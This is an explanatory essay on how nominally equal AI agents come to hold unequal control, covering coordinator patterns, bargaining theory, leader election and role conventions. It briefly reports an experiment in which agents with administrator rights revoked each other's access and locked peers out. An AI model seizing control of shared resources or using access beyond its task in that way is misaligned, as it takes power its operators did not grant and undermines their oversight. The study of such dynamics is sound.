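# How multi-agent AI systems with nominally equal agents allocate authority and control

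## What it means for AI agents to be equal, and how equality can fail

A multi-agent AI system is a group of AI programs, called agents, that work on a shared job or on related jobs by exchanging messages or changing the same files. In many such systems the agents start out equal, in that they all run on the same model, have the same tools, and have no title that lets them give orders to the others. Whether they stay equal depends on what "equal" covers.

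### Agents and the ways of connecting them

Most current agents run on a large language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. The model itself produces only text, so a developer who wants it to do more describes tools in its instructions, such as a web search or a command that runs code. The model writes out a call to a tool, and the surrounding software executes the call and returns the result. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems* (Weber, 2026) defines "agent" broadly, as any component that takes a prompt and returns a response, with or without tools. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) lists four stricter requirements from older research, which are autonomy, timely reaction to change, initiative in pursuing goals, and the ability to deal with other agents.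 It also describes a continuing dispute over how far language-model agents meet them.

According to Weber, the prompt defines an agent far more than the model does. Two agents with the same model and prompt therefore start out literally equal. But the surrounding software holds the passwords and executes the tool calls, so what each agent can do depends on settings outside the model.

One of the four main ways designers connect agents is the coordinator-and-workers pattern, in which one agent splits the job into subtasks, writes instructions for the workers and combines their results. Most information then passes through the coordinator. Anthropic's guide *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) gives the example of a worker that finds a login flaw while checking code for security. The flaw matters to another worker reviewing the program's architecture, but that worker learns of it only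 if the coordinator notices the connection and passes the finding on.

In a fixed sequence, the designer sets the steps in advance, and each agent's output becomes the next agent's input. The sequence may branch, but no model builds it during the run. No agent gives orders, but each must work with what earlier agents produced.

Agents that share a message board don't need a go-between, because they all read from and write to a common file or database and act on what they find there. The system still needs a rule for stopping. One option Anthropic describes is to designate an agent to decide when the board holds a good enough answer, which gives one peer control over when everyone's work ends.

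The remaining pattern is direct exchange, in which peers message one another and divide the work by discussion, vote or auction. The software that carries the messages can simply deliver them as addressed. If it is a router that selects which agents receive which messages, the system again has a centre, even if no agent is formally in charge.

Systems of nominally equal agents, or peers, are less common than centralised ones. Weber found that the most common designs in published case studies of deployed systems were those with a coordinator and workers, along with a simpler variant in which a central agent only routes requests. This evidence is narrow because the case studies all came from a single software platform. *InconLens* (2026), a paper on diagnosing faults in agent systems, also lists centralised designs among the most widely used, and Anthropic recommends starting with a coordinator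 for most purposes.

### Authority and control

Authority is a recognised right to decide something, or to give instructions that others are bound to follow. Control means determining what others do or what the group does, with or without such a right. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) draws this distinction for human organisations, calling the right to decide "formal authority" and effective control over decisions "real authority". In its model, a boss can always overrule a subordinate, but does so only when she knows enough about the available projects to pick a better one. Suppose she learns what the projects are worth with probability *E*, and the subordinate learns it independently with probability *e*. The subordinate's choice then goes through with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*. With a busy boss (*E* = 0.2) and a diligent subordinate (*e* = 0.9),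 the subordinate makes the decision 72% of the time despite having no formal authority.

Control can be concentrated in one of several nominally equal agents even when none has authority over the others. For example, three coding agents, A, B and C, might have the same model, instructions and permission to read, write and test code. To avoid clashes, the designer lets only A merge finished changes into the main copy of the program. A must merge any change that passes the tests and has no right to tell B or C what to write, so the agents have equal authority. But B and C still depend on A to get their changes into the main copy.

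A does have more control than B and C, however, because it picks the order in which it handles the queue. If it merges its own changes first, B and C must rework theirs to fit. If it leaves one of C's changes until the end of the day, any work C planned to build on that change has to wait. After a few such delays, B and C may start asking A what changes it prefers before they write anything. None of this breaks a rule, and it could happen without A trying to gain influence, for example if A habitually takes the shortest change first.

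Agents described as peers in their prompts can still have unequal control. *Async multi-agent orchestration* (Chen, 2026), a sample program that Anthropic published, runs three agents with the same two messaging tools and tells each that the other two are its peers. One agent is also told, in a single extra line, that it is the lead. Nothing in the code makes the other two obey it, but the program ends the run when the lead finishes, cancelling the others even if they are still working. In the printed run, the lead introduced itself to the others as "the coordinator for our group", a description that appears nowhere in its instructions. The three agents are not strictly nominally equal, since the designer gave one of them a title, but the lead's control over when the run ends comes from the code rather than from that title.

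### What nominal equality leaves unequal

Equal rank fixes very little about the conditions in which agents work. Five things usually differ even between copies of one model.

The order in which agents act is the easiest source of inequality to overlook. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a trial in which 30 agents came online together to build a game, and 18 of them created a code branch with the same name. Agents that are near-copies tend to try the same thing, so the one that acts first can set the terms for the rest, perhaps only because of a few milliseconds of network delay.

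Agents' remaining budgets also become unequal as they work. Chen's program allows each agent 20 calls to the model by default. An agent that has used 18 of them answering messages can no longer take on a large task, and the other agents will decide how the job ends. Budget also affects an agent's outside option, meaning what it can get if it stops cooperating, because an agent with many calls left could redo the work alone.

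Two agents have different information as soon as they have read different files, but knowing more does not by itself give an agent control. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, and the facts that favoured the right one were scattered among individual members. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time, but groups running the Claude model Mythos 5 did so in about 85% of episodes, and groups running other models in only 17 to 36%. In most groups, the agents with the decisive knowledge failed to bring it up or failed to persuade the others. An informed subordinate in Aghion and Tirole's model can get a proposal accepted more easily, because the boss knows that she is uninformed and has good reason to accept it.

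Equal permissions may not last if they let agents revoke each other's permissions. Anthropic set three copies of one model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. At first, none of them knew the others existed. All three had administrator rights, and in many runs one agent used them to revoke the others' rights and lock them out.

Finally, agents can be unequal because of the tasks they are assigned. An agent that happens to be assigned the database design decides much of what the agent building the web page can do. If the division of tasks is fixed, the same agent has that advantage on every job.

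### Four things called hierarchy

A hierarchy is a pattern in which control runs mostly one way between agents, so that an observer can rank them. Writers use the word for several different relations. Grossi, Dignum and colleagues argue in *Foundations of organizational structures in multiagent systems* that organisational structure has at least three dimensions: power, coordination and control. Moore (2025) treats control and the flow of information as separate axes in *A Taxonomy of Hierarchical Multi-Agent Systems*, since agents may take orders from one source and still communicate freely with everyone. For agents that start equal, it is useful to distinguish four senses of hierarchy.

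| Sense | What runs one way | Among the three coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| Command | Instructions that others are bound to follow | The designer tells B and C to take assignments from A |
| Dependence | The need for something another agent supplies or permits | B and C cannot finish until A merges |
| Influence | Changes of course in response to another agent's proposals | B and C adopt A's designs far more often than A adopts theirs |
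| Status | Deference | B and C drop their objections once A disagrees, even on subjects A knows nothing about |

Any of these can occur without the rest. C might depend on A for every merge but ignore A's opinions about design. B might have great influence because its proposals are good, even if no other agent depends on it or defers to it. Command and status count as hierarchy in the strict sense only if they change what the other agents do, so an agent with the title of lead has no control if the others ignore it.

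Command, dependence and status also have different causes. Deleting the sentence in a prompt that puts one agent in charge removes command. Dependence remains until somebody changes who holds the merge permission. Status may outlast both changes, because the agents keep reading a message history that shows who deferred to whom.

### When a hierarchy counts as stable

One agent getting its way once does not make a hierarchy. Calling a hierarchy stable requires showing three things.

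The first test is asymmetry, meaning that agent A changes what agent B does clearly more than B changes what A does, and by more than chance would produce. Two agents that each lead in their own speciality do not meet this test if their effects on each other roughly cancel. Showing asymmetry requires a record of which agent changed the other's actions. Counting messages is not enough, because an agent that sends many messages may have no effect on the others.

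The ranking also has to persist over many rounds, and preferably across different jobs. Control can be strong without persisting, as a trial at Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, shows. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes coding agents of equal status that claimed tasks through a shared file, which only one agent at a time could lock and edit. Agents held the lock too long or forgot to release it, and twenty of them slowed to the output of two or three. An agent controlled all the others while it held the lock, but Lin reports no agent that stayed dominant. The lockouts in Anthropic's rewriting experiment were starker, but some of them were also temporary. In some runs with its Mythos models, the winner restored the others' access and the three agreed to a truce.

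Recovery after a disturbance is the most demanding test and probably the most informative. Suppose A goes offline for an hour and B does the merging in its place. If B and C go back to deferring to A soon after it returns, something is actively maintaining the ranking. If they don't, the ranking may have lasted only because nothing had disturbed it. Permanently giving B the merge permission tests whether the hierarchy depends on the position or on the agent holding it. If deference moves to B as well, it depends on the position.

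Moore describes systems in which agents start out alike and one takes the lead because it has the most information or the best vantage point, then hands the role over when conditions change. This asymmetry doesn't create a lasting ranking, and it may be what a designer wants for many jobs.

### From designed organisation to emergent organisation

Researchers worked on these questions for decades before language models, mostly as design problems. An early landmark is the Contract Net, a set of rules by which networked computers hand out work among themselves. *The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) illustrates it with a network that tracks vehicle traffic. A computer with processing power but no sensors announces that it needs sensor data, and states who may bid, what a bid must contain and when bidding closes. Sensor stations rank the announcements they have received by distance and bid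 to the nearest announcer. The announcer, now the task's "manager", picks a set of bidders that covers its area and tells each one which sensors to use. A winning bidder may split its task and announce the parts, which makes it the manager of those parts.

Manager and contractor are roles in this scheme that any computer can take, often both at once for different contracts. Smith stressed that no computer is "statically tied to a control hierarchy", but he also noted that repeated contracting produces a hierarchical control structure. Moore, 45 years later, uses the same protocol as his classic example of centralised control, with a manager at the centre of a star. The two descriptions are compatible because they cover different time spans. The manager controls the contractor within a single contract, but over many contracts control stays one-way only if the same computers keep becoming managers.

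Horling and Lesser (2005), in *A survey of multi-agent organizational paradigms*, define an organisation as the roles, relationships and authority structures that govern a system's behaviour. They compare nine types, including hierarchies, teams, coalitions and markets, and argue that no type is best everywhere, so the designer should choose according to the goals, resources and environment. They also note that structure can develop on its own. For example, an overloaded agent may copy itself and give the copy some of its work, and if the copy is subordinate, the two identical programs form a hierarchy. They distinguish organisations that follow a script, organisations that some agent or group imposes, and organisations that emerge from the agents' own actions, but they mention the last kind only briefly, among topics they leave for others.

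A designer can specify who reports to whom among language-model agents, or that nobody reports to anybody, but those instructions are only one of several influences on what the agents do. According to Bădică and colleagues, older agents ran on explicitly programmed beliefs, goals and plans, whereas the behaviour of language-model agents comes from a model's training, its prompt and its memory. A computer in the Contract Net, for example, bids because a programmer wrote a procedure for bidding, and it cannot try to win the manager's favour or take over the manager's role. Language-model agents also negotiate in ordinary language, which is flexible but can be misread. Their training may conflict with the designer's instructions too. Some critics cited by Bădică and colleagues argue that developers mostly tune these models to answer users' requests, not to deal with other agents. Anthropic's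 researchers found that current agents work well when they can treat one another as tools, but struggle with long-lived peers that have goals of their own and "no clear hierarchy between them".

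## What bargaining theory predicts when agents have unequal outside options

An agent that can do well alone has less to lose when its partners refuse to cooperate. Bargaining theory, a branch of game theory, predicts exactly how much that advantage is worth. The prediction depends on whether the agent receives the payoff from its outside option during the disagreement or only after it leaves the negotiation.

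### Nash's solution

Suppose agents A and B work for different users and can earn 10 units together and divide them as they like. Either could do something else instead. *PieArena* (2026), a negotiation benchmark for language models, treats a deal as possible only if it leaves every party better off than its best outside option would.

Many divisions usually meet this condition. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash listed properties that a reasonable settlement should have, for example that it wastes nothing and treats parties in identical positions identically, and proved that exactly one division has all of them. As LaCroix and O'Connor (2021), in *Power by Association*, explain, it is the division that maximises

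(*u*₁ − *d*₁) × (*u*₂ − *d*₂)

where *u*₁ and *u*₂ are what the two parties get from the deal, and *d*₁ and *d*₂, the disagreement points, are what they get without one.

If both disagreement points are 0, the product of the agents' gains is largest when each takes 5. If A can get 4 without a deal and B can get nothing, an even split gives (5 − 4) × 5 = 5, whereas a 7/3 split gives the maximum, 3 × 3 = 9. When the agents can divide the surplus freely and value each unit equally, a simpler method gives the same answer. Each agent first takes its disagreement payoff, and they split the rest evenly, so A gets 4 + 3 = 7 and B gets 0 + 3 = 3. Each extra unit A could earn alone therefore raises its payoff from the deal by half a unit.

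Nash assumed that the parties were "equal in bargaining skill", which fits two copies of one model better than it fits most pairs of people. Under this assumption, A's larger share comes entirely from its position.

### When a threat to leave is empty

Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model adds the haggling that Nash's formula leaves out. The parties take turns making offers, and each round of delay reduces the value of any deal. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) surveys this model and its variants.

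Suppose two agents are dividing 10 units of value, and each round of delay reduces the value by 10%. The agent making an offer can keep some amount *x*. The other agent could refuse and make its own offer in the next round, which would be worth 0.9*x* to it now, so it accepts nothing less than 0.9*x*. The two amounts must add up to 10, so *x* is about 5.26 and the agent that accepts gets about 4.74. Rational agents settle in the first round. As the delay between offers shrinks, the advantage of going first disappears and the split approaches 5/5.

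Now suppose B makes the first offer and A can leave after refusing it. If A's outside option is worth 4, A does better by refusing and staying, which is worth 4.74, so the option doesn't change the outcome. If the option is worth 6, A would leave unless offered at least that much. B therefore offers 6 and keeps 4, which it prefers to getting nothing. The outside-option principle is that an option matters only if it is worth more than the holder would get by continuing to bargain, and even then the holder gets only the option's value.

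| What A can get alone (B can get 0) | A receives it during the disagreement | A receives it only by leaving |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5/5 | 5/5 |
| 4 | 7/3 | 5/5 |
| 6 | 8/2 | 6/4 |

Economists had often used outside options as the disagreement points in Nash's formula. *An outside option experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989) tested this practice against the outside-option principle with human bargainers, and the principle predicted the results better. People may respond even less to their bargaining positions than theory predicts. In *The effects of bargaining institution and the 50–50 norm* (Anbarci and Feltovich, 2017), subjects had to earn their disagreement payoffs. In about a quarter of cases, one bargainer's disagreement payoff was more than half of the total, so an even split would have left that person worse off than no deal. Subjects still under-responded to their bargaining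 positions.

### Which model fits a given system

A strike shows the difference between the two models. Part-time wages that a worker earns during the strike count as a disagreement payoff because they reduce the worker's losses from waiting. A job offer elsewhere affects the bargain only if the worker would resign to take it. Likewise, the 7/3 prediction applies if A can keep running profitable jobs of its own while B considers an offer, but 5/5 is the better prediction if A can earn its 4 units only by abandoning the shared project and starting again.

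In an intermediate case, which may be common in software, a crash or a time limit that the agents cannot foresee may end the talks even though neither agent wants to leave. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, showed that alternating offers lead to Nash's solution whether the pressure to agree comes from impatience or from such a risk of breakdown. If a breakdown would leave A with 4 and B with 0, and this risk matters much more than delay, A again gets 7 and B gets 3.

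Small changes in the rules can also upset the outside-option principle. In the version above, an agent has to hear an offer before it can leave, so its partner always has a last chance to keep it. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein describe a variant by Avner Shaked in which a party can leave as soon as the other side refuses its offer. That variant has several equilibria (outcomes from which neither party gains by changing its plan alone). In some, the other side believes the threat that an offer is final, and in others it doesn't. The designer of an agent system chooses between these rules, perhaps unknowingly, by deciding whether an agent can close a channel before it reads a counteroffer. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein also found it worrying that John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten had reached strikingly different conclusions about outside options from a related model.

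Differences in patience can matter as much as outside options. When offers follow one another quickly and B loses value from delay at twice A's rate, A gets two thirds of the surplus. The prediction is more extreme if each round costs a fixed amount, as a call to a language model does. If a round costs A 0.1 units and B 0.2, A gets all 10 units when it makes the first offer and 9.9 when B does. Real agents may not follow this prediction closely, but it shows that a small difference in running costs can have a large effect on the split.

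With three agents, the predictions become less definite. If all three must consent, and each values an agreement in the next round at least half as much as the same agreement now, every division is an equilibrium of one natural version of the game. If any two can go ahead without the third, outside options arise within the group, because an agent bargaining with one partner can turn to the other. *Bargaining with Outside Options* (Binmore and Eguia, 2017) reviews such cases. In some of them, the theory determines how each pair would divide its surplus but not which pair forms, which may depend on chance.

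### How an advantage becomes a convention

Agents that work together for weeks bargain repeatedly and learn what to expect from one another. In *The Emergence of Classes in a Multi-Agent Bargaining Model*, Axtell, Epstein and Young (2000) simulated how such learning can produce lasting inequality among agents that start out equal.

In each match, two randomly chosen agents each demand 30, 50 or 70% of a pie. Each gets what it demanded if the demands add up to no more than 100%, and otherwise both get nothing. Each agent remembers its most recent opponents' demands, uses them to predict what the next opponent will demand, and usually makes the demand with the highest expected payoff. Occasionally it picks a demand at random instead. All agents have the same outside option, since an agent that fails to reach a deal always gets nothing.

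Under these rules, expectations can sustain themselves. A demand of 30 always succeeds, but a demand of 50 fails against an opponent who demands 70. If an agent expects to face a demand of 70 more than 40% of the time, asking for 50 will get it less than 30 on average, so it does better to ask for 30, and its opponents then learn to expect that.

When all the agents looked alike, the population either settled on even splits or got stuck in conflict, with agents sometimes demanding 70 percent of the pie and sometimes 30. In one run with conflict, the average share was only about a quarter of the pie. But no classes formed, because individual agents kept switching between aggression and submission.

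The outcome could change when agents carried a visible but meaningless tag, "dark" or "light", and kept separate memories of opponents with each tag. Axtell and colleagues ran this version with 50 agents of each kind and a memory of 20 matches. In some runs, the groups reached equality. In one other run, after 225 periods, dark agents demanded 70 from light agents, who accepted 30, while each group divided pies evenly among its own members. In another, the dark agents dominated the light agents, who were also in conflict among themselves.

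Axtell and colleagues report that equality is the most likely state in the very long run if memories are long, the population is much larger than the memory length, and random demands are rare. But even without tags, ten agents with a memory of 13 matches took more than 100,000 periods on average to move from the state of conflict to even splits, and this time grew exponentially with memory length and population size. Moves from a class system to equality were so rare that the researchers did not try to time them systematically. A class system persists through small disturbances, even though it began by chance.

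The result depends on agents generalising about everyone who carries the same tag. Copies of a language model can carry tags such as names, job titles or the name of the user they serve. For the result to apply, they would also need memory that lasts between jobs, which many agents have only if their developer provides it.

Adding a real difference in bargaining position makes one of the two unequal conventions likelier than the other. Bruner and O'Connor (2016), in *Power, Bargaining, and Collaboration*, studied this with models of academics who divide the work and credit for joint projects. They represented power in three ways, which O'Connor, in *If Evolution Favours Fairness, Why Does Inequality Persist?*, summarises:

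- One group gets more than the other when bargaining fails. That group becomes likelier to end up with the larger share.
- One group has a higher background income, so that each bargain matters less to it. It too becomes likelier to get the larger share.
- One group gets more from working alone instead of bargaining at all. As this outside option rises, the group becomes increasingly unlikely to end up with poor terms.

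Background income, which arrives whether or not there is a deal, matters in these evolutionary models because it affects how a group learns, even though it doesn't strengthen any threat the group could make. In Nash's formula it has no effect, because it adds the same amount to *u* and *d* and cancels out.

In her lecture slides *Dynamics of Inequity*, O'Connor (2025) explains that a group with a better disagreement payoff has little incentive to learn to make low demands. In the pie game with demands of 30, 50 and 70, for example, an agent that gets nothing from a clash gives in and demands 30 once it expects a demand of 70 more than 40% of the time. If it gets 20 from a clash, that threshold rises to two thirds. It therefore holds out for longer, and the other group learns to expect this.

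One agent's better outside option can benefit its whole group. LaCroix and O'Connor simulated ten agents in two equal groups and gave one agent a better disagreement payoff. The higher that payoff, the more often the agent's whole group got the larger share. Members of the other group learned to accommodate the advantaged agent and treated the rest of its group the same way. The effect also appeared when agents kept a separate memory of each partner and used their general experience only with partners they did not yet know well. If language-model agents learned in this way, giving one copy a large budget could improve the terms for every copy with the same label.

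O'Connor infers that power compounds, because an advantage brings better terms, which bring more power in later bargains. Whether it does depends on what agents keep from each bargain. Under Nash's rule with options of 4 and 0, A gets 7 and B gets 3. If each agent adds 10% of its share to its outside option, the options become 4.7 and 0.3 and the next split is 7.2/2.8, so the gap widens. If each agent's option is instead 40% of its last share, the options become 2.8 and 1.2, the next split is 5.8/4.2, and the gap soon fades. An agent whose budget resets after every job cannot build an advantage this way, although the expectations it has created may persist.

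### From a larger share to control

No agent in these models commands another, though some, such as the dark agents in the simulation by Axtell and colleagues, get a larger share of the resource. LaCroix and O'Connor distinguish power *to* act from power *over* others, and place their own models closer to the first, since a better disagreement payoff works by changing what its holder is willing to risk. These models therefore don't by themselves explain how one agent gains control over another.

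*Power-Dependence Relations* (1962), by the sociologist Richard Emerson, defines A's power over B as the amount of resistance by B that A could overcome, and argues that this power equals B's dependence on A. B's dependence rises with how much B wants something that A controls, and falls with how easily B can get it elsewhere. A better outside option for B therefore reduces A's power over it. If only agent A can merge finished code, agent B depends on A, but A may depend just as much on B for code worth merging. Each then has a lot of power over the other, but neither has an advantage, because that would require one to depend less than the other. The paper also lists ways the weaker party can restore the balance, such as wanting the thing less, finding another source or forming a coalition.

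B's dependence lets A demand something, but A may prefer more credit or less work to the right to give orders. Nash's rule can show when A would choose command. Suppose that the right to decide the design is worth 3 units to A, and that accepting A's decisions lowers B's payoff by 1. Giving A the right then raises the total from 10 to 12. With outside options of 4 for A and 0 for B, A should end up with 8 and B with 4. A therefore takes command and 5 of the original 10 units, instead of the 7 it would have received without command.

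If command is instead worth 3 to B, and B having it lowers A's payoff by 1, the final payoffs are still 8 for A and 4 for B, but B takes command. B keeps 1 unit of the original 10 and A takes 9. As long as the agents can adjust their shares freely, outside options determine how well each agent does overall, and command goes to whichever agent values it more, even if that agent has the worse outside option.

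This changes if the agents cannot adjust their shares, for example because each user receives a fixed credit of 5. Suppose giving A command raises A's payoff by only 1 and lowers B's by 2, a net loss. If both outside options are 0, Nash's product is 5 × 5 = 25 without command and 6 × 3 = 18 with it, so the agents stay equal. If A's outside option is 4 while B's stays at 0, the products are 1 × 5 = 5 and 2 × 3 = 6, so A gets command. A better outside option leads to hierarchy here because the agents can bargain over who decides, and A has no other way to benefit from its advantage.

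The agreement must also be binding, because if B only promises to follow instructions, it can renegotiate as soon as its bargaining position improves. But if B gives A a permission that only A can return, A may keep its authority even after losing the advantage that led B to agree.

### Agents with one shared reward

If A and B both care only about the total value of the job, neither can gain at the other's expense, so they have nothing to bargain over. The alternating-offers model assumes opposed preferences, so it does not apply to them. A's ability to earn 4 units alone is useful to the team but gives A no reason to threaten to leave. The two agents may still disagree about which plan is best, but neither gains by blocking a plan it believes is better.

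This objection is correct for agents that share one reward. The clearest exception is agents that serve separate users, since each has a different party to satisfy. Agents within one company can also have conflicting interests if their tasks are separate. For example, an agent whose instructions cover only the database may favour a design that saves it work but makes more work for the agent building the web page. An agent whose task nobody else can do then has an especially strong bargaining position.

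The effect of limited budgets is less clear. A team with one reward can use its remaining model calls wherever they help most. But if each agent must finish its own part with its own allotment, every call A uses to help B is one A can't use for itself, so the agent with calls to spare is in the stronger position.

### How language-model agents bargain

Real agents may not follow any of these theories. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba in 9,840 negotiations. A buyer who knew the demand for a product bargained over quantity and payment with a seller who did not know it. The prompts included the payoff formulas and how much value each side would lose through delay, but no instructions on what to offer.

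Some agents failed to use even the simplest outside option, which is to refuse a bad deal. Of the negotiations between the weakest models, 19.2% ended in a contract that lost money for one party. The figure was 0.6% for mid-level models and zero for the strongest. An agent that accepts a loss does worse than it would by walking away, so a stronger bargaining position cannot reliably help it. Liang and Xu also cite a study by Chen and Huang in which language-model suppliers bargained with human retailers and behaved stably only when given a minimum acceptable profit.

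The effect of patience fits the theory better. Among the factors that the experiment varied, the stated costs of delay explained 90% of the variation in how the parties divided the surplus. The person who deploys an agent can choose the patience stated in its prompt, whatever delay really costs, so two copies of one model could get quite different terms because of a single number in their instructions. But this result doesn't settle whether an agent would ignore a partner's empty threat to leave, as the outside-option principle requires. The contrast between outside options of 4 and 6 is a better test of that.

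The agents also took longer to agree than theory predicts. They reached agreement in 98.9% of negotiations but took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 for perfectly rational parties. Under the experiment's penalties for delay, the extra rounds destroyed between 21% and 34% of the available value.

When copies of the same model bargained with each other, they did not always split evenly. The buyer's average share was 40% for OpenAI's models, 50% for Google's and 70% for Alibaba's Qwen models. The buyer had private information, so the two roles were unequal, but they were unequal in the same way for every company's models. The differences between companies persisted when Liang and Xu restricted the agents to numerical offers or removed the cost of delay. How much an agent gains from a given position therefore depends partly on which model it runs on, even when its opponent runs on the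 same one.

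## How a fixed division of tasks creates unequal control

Agents that share one reward have nothing to bargain over, but they must still divide the work. This can be hard for identical agents, because dividing the work requires them to act differently. Whatever makes them act differently may also determine which agent gets the more influential job.

### Why identical agents cannot choose a leader

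Suppose two agents need exactly one of them to be coordinator, but they run the same program, start in the same state, receive the same inputs and use no randomness. In the first round they compute the same thing and send each other the same message, so they begin the next round in identical states, and the same happens in every later round. If one ever declares itself coordinator, so does the other. For the same reason, they cannot split two different tasks between them.

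Computer scientists call this problem leader election. In 1980 Dana Angluin made the symmetry argument for anonymous networks, in which the computers have no distinguishing names. Aspnes (2020) gives a general version in *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems*, where computers that run the same program and have equivalent neighbours can stay in the same state as each other forever. Sometimes a computer's position breaks the symmetry. In a line of three computers, only the middle one has two neighbours, so it can safely become the leader, but in a ring every computer has the same surroundings.

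Agents can use random numbers to break a tie. If both agents flip a coin each round until the results differ, the chance that they are still tied after ten rounds is 1 in 1,024. No fixed number of rounds guarantees a result, because the coins could keep matching. Angluin's model allowed two neighbours to toss a shared coin that always produces one winner and one loser, which is enough for a pair. *Exact Quantum Algorithms for the Leader Election Problem* (2007) recounts her proof that, even with this coin, infinitely many network layouts have no method that is certain to elect one leader in bounded time. The computers may also need to know how many of them there are. Aspnes describes a large ring whose two halves happen to get the same coin flips, so each half elects a leader.

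A more direct method is to give every computer a unique number and make the one with the highest number the leader. In a ring, each computer sends its number to the next one, and passes on a number it receives only if it is higher than any it has already seen, including its own. Only the highest number gets all the way round, so the computer that receives its own number back becomes the leader. *Deterministic Leader Election in Anonymous Radio Networks* (Miller, Pelc and Yadav, 2020) shows that different starting times can also break the symmetry in some networks.

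These methods affect hierarchy very differently. If two agents flip a coin before each of 100 jobs, each agent coordinates about 50 of them. Under the highest-number rule, the same agent coordinates all 100. In one standard procedure, the highest-numbered computer takes the role back as soon as it restarts after a crash. Its position therefore persists and recovers from disruption, as a stable hierarchy requires, even though it depends only on the numbering.

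Language-model agents usually have some randomness, but without it, different titles may not be enough to make them act differently. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) found in *Theory of Scene* that copies of one model with the randomness turned off never managed to divide a set of targets, even when one was labelled "Leader" and the other "Follower". Labels help only if the agents also share a rule about what an agent with each label does.

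### Games that need two different roles

In a complementary coordination game, two agents do well only if they do different things. In her lecture slides *Evolving a Gendered Division of Labor*, O'Connor (2025) gives the example of the tango, in which one partner must lead and the other follow. The table applies this structure to two coding agents and lists the first agent's payoff first.

| | Other agent designs | Other agent builds |
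|---|---|---|
| **Agent designs** | 0, 0 | 3, 1 |
| **Agent builds** | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |

Watkins and Smead (2020), in a review of O'Connor's book *The Origins of Unfairness*, apply these payoffs to a large population whose members meet at random and copy successful behaviour. Without labels, the population settles at one quarter builders and three quarters designers. Builders then succeed three quarters of the time and get 1 for each success, while designers succeed a quarter of the time and get 3, so both average 0.75. Most meetings fail because only three in eight pair a designer with a builder.

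Suppose half the agents are labelled green and half blue, and by convention the green agent designs and the blue agent builds whenever the two meet. In these meetings, the green agent gets 3 and the blue agent gets 1. A blue agent that tried to design would get nothing, because its green partner would be designing too. A blue agent that builds also gets more than the 0.75 it would average without labels. Agents can therefore sustain an unequal convention without force or deception.

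O'Connor's slides describe how a population reaches such a convention. If members of each type copy their own type's most successful members, the types inevitably move into complementary roles. When the types are equally able, it is arbitrary which one gets the better role. *The Origins of Unfairness* uses models like this one to explain how categories such as gender help people coordinate but also lead to inequality.

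Watkins and Smead object that two categories are a poor way to coordinate. If the categories are equal in size and meetings are random, half of all meetings pair agents with the same label, who still have no way to divide the roles. With three equal categories, the share falls to a third. In 1,000 simulations where both a two-way and a three-way distinction were available, 61.1% of populations ended up using the three-way one. Agents can coordinate in every meeting if they use a trait that differs for every individual, such as height.

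Agents with serial numbers already have such a trait. If the agent with the higher number always designs, no meeting fails and the average payoff rises to 2. But the highest-numbered agent now gets 3 every time, the lowest gets 1 every time, and the others' average payoffs fall in between, in order of their numbers.

Under some payoffs, a role can persist even if it leaves its holder worse off than having no roles at all. *Role Differentiation as Ignition of a Collective Information Engine* (Puelma Touzel, 2026) uses a game in which two agents each either go or defer. If both go, they lose 1 each, if both defer, they get 3 each, and if only one goes, it gets 6 and the other gets 2. Without roles, agents settle on going half the time and average 2.5. An agent that always defers while the other goes gets only 2, but it would lose 1 if it went too, so it has no reason to stop deferring.

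Puelma Touzel also shows how agents could acquire roles from their own histories, without a designer labeling them. Each agent has a record of past actions that its partners can observe imperfectly. An agent whose record of going is stronger than its partner's tends to go again, which strengthens the record further. A small chance difference grows into lasting roles if the product of four factors is above one, and otherwise fades. The factors are how long records last, how well agents process what they observe, how clearly they see the records, and how strongly the shared convention links record to role. Puelma Touzel derived this condition mathematically and illustrated it with 2,500 simulated agents that follow simple rules.

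### How a role becomes a source of control

A role gives its holder control over others if they need what it supplies, which is not true of every better-paid role. Alesina and colleagues (2013), cited by O'Connor, found that men have more economic advantage and power in societies that traditionally farmed with ploughs than in those that used hoes. Usually only men were strong enough to plough, so they controlled food production.

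In the earlier example of three coding agents, only A can merge finished changes. Suppose B and C each write eight changes a day. If A can merge 20 a day, it merges every change promptly and has little to decide. If it can merge only ten, six are left over every day, and A's choices determine whose work gets into the program. A has the same formal rights in both cases, but it has far more control when changes arrive faster than it can merge them.

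The Shapley value, a standard tool of game theory, measures how much a group's success depends on each member. It is the average value an agent adds when it joins the team, taken over all possible orders in which the agents could join one at a time. If only A can merge changes and no agent may merge its own, a job worth 1 needs A and at least one of B and C.

| Order of joining | Agent that makes the job possible |
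|---|---|
| A, B, C | B |
| A, C, B | C |
| B, A, C | A |
| B, C, A | A |
| C, A, B | A |
| C, B, A | A |

A gets the credit in four of the six orders, so its share is 2/3, while B and C get 1/6 each. With nine programmers instead of two, A's share would be 9/10. B and C have small shares because each can replace the other. If the job needed all three agents, each would get 1/3, even with a fixed division of tasks.

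Like Nash's bargaining solution, the Shapley value doesn't describe how actual haggling would go. If B and C undercut each other to win A's cooperation, A could end up with nearly everything. For agents that share one reward, the shares indicate how much the team depends on each agent, not what each is paid.

Practice can also make an agent hard to replace. Suppose each of the three agents initially needs ten model calls to change the database. A gets the task, keeps notes, and soon needs only four. Giving the next database task to B would now take six extra calls, so a team trying to save calls chooses A again, and the gap may widen. The others also have a reason to accept A's design preferences, as long as doing so takes them fewer than six extra calls.

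Practice also gives A knowledge that the others cannot easily check. If A objects that a proposed change would corrupt old records, B must either accept this or use calls to investigate. A is then in much the same position as Aghion and Tirole's informed subordinate. Knowledge alone often failed to persuade the groups in Anthropic's experiments, but it is more likely to give a specialist control if the group also needs the specialist to carry out the decision.

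### Hold-up and the control of assets

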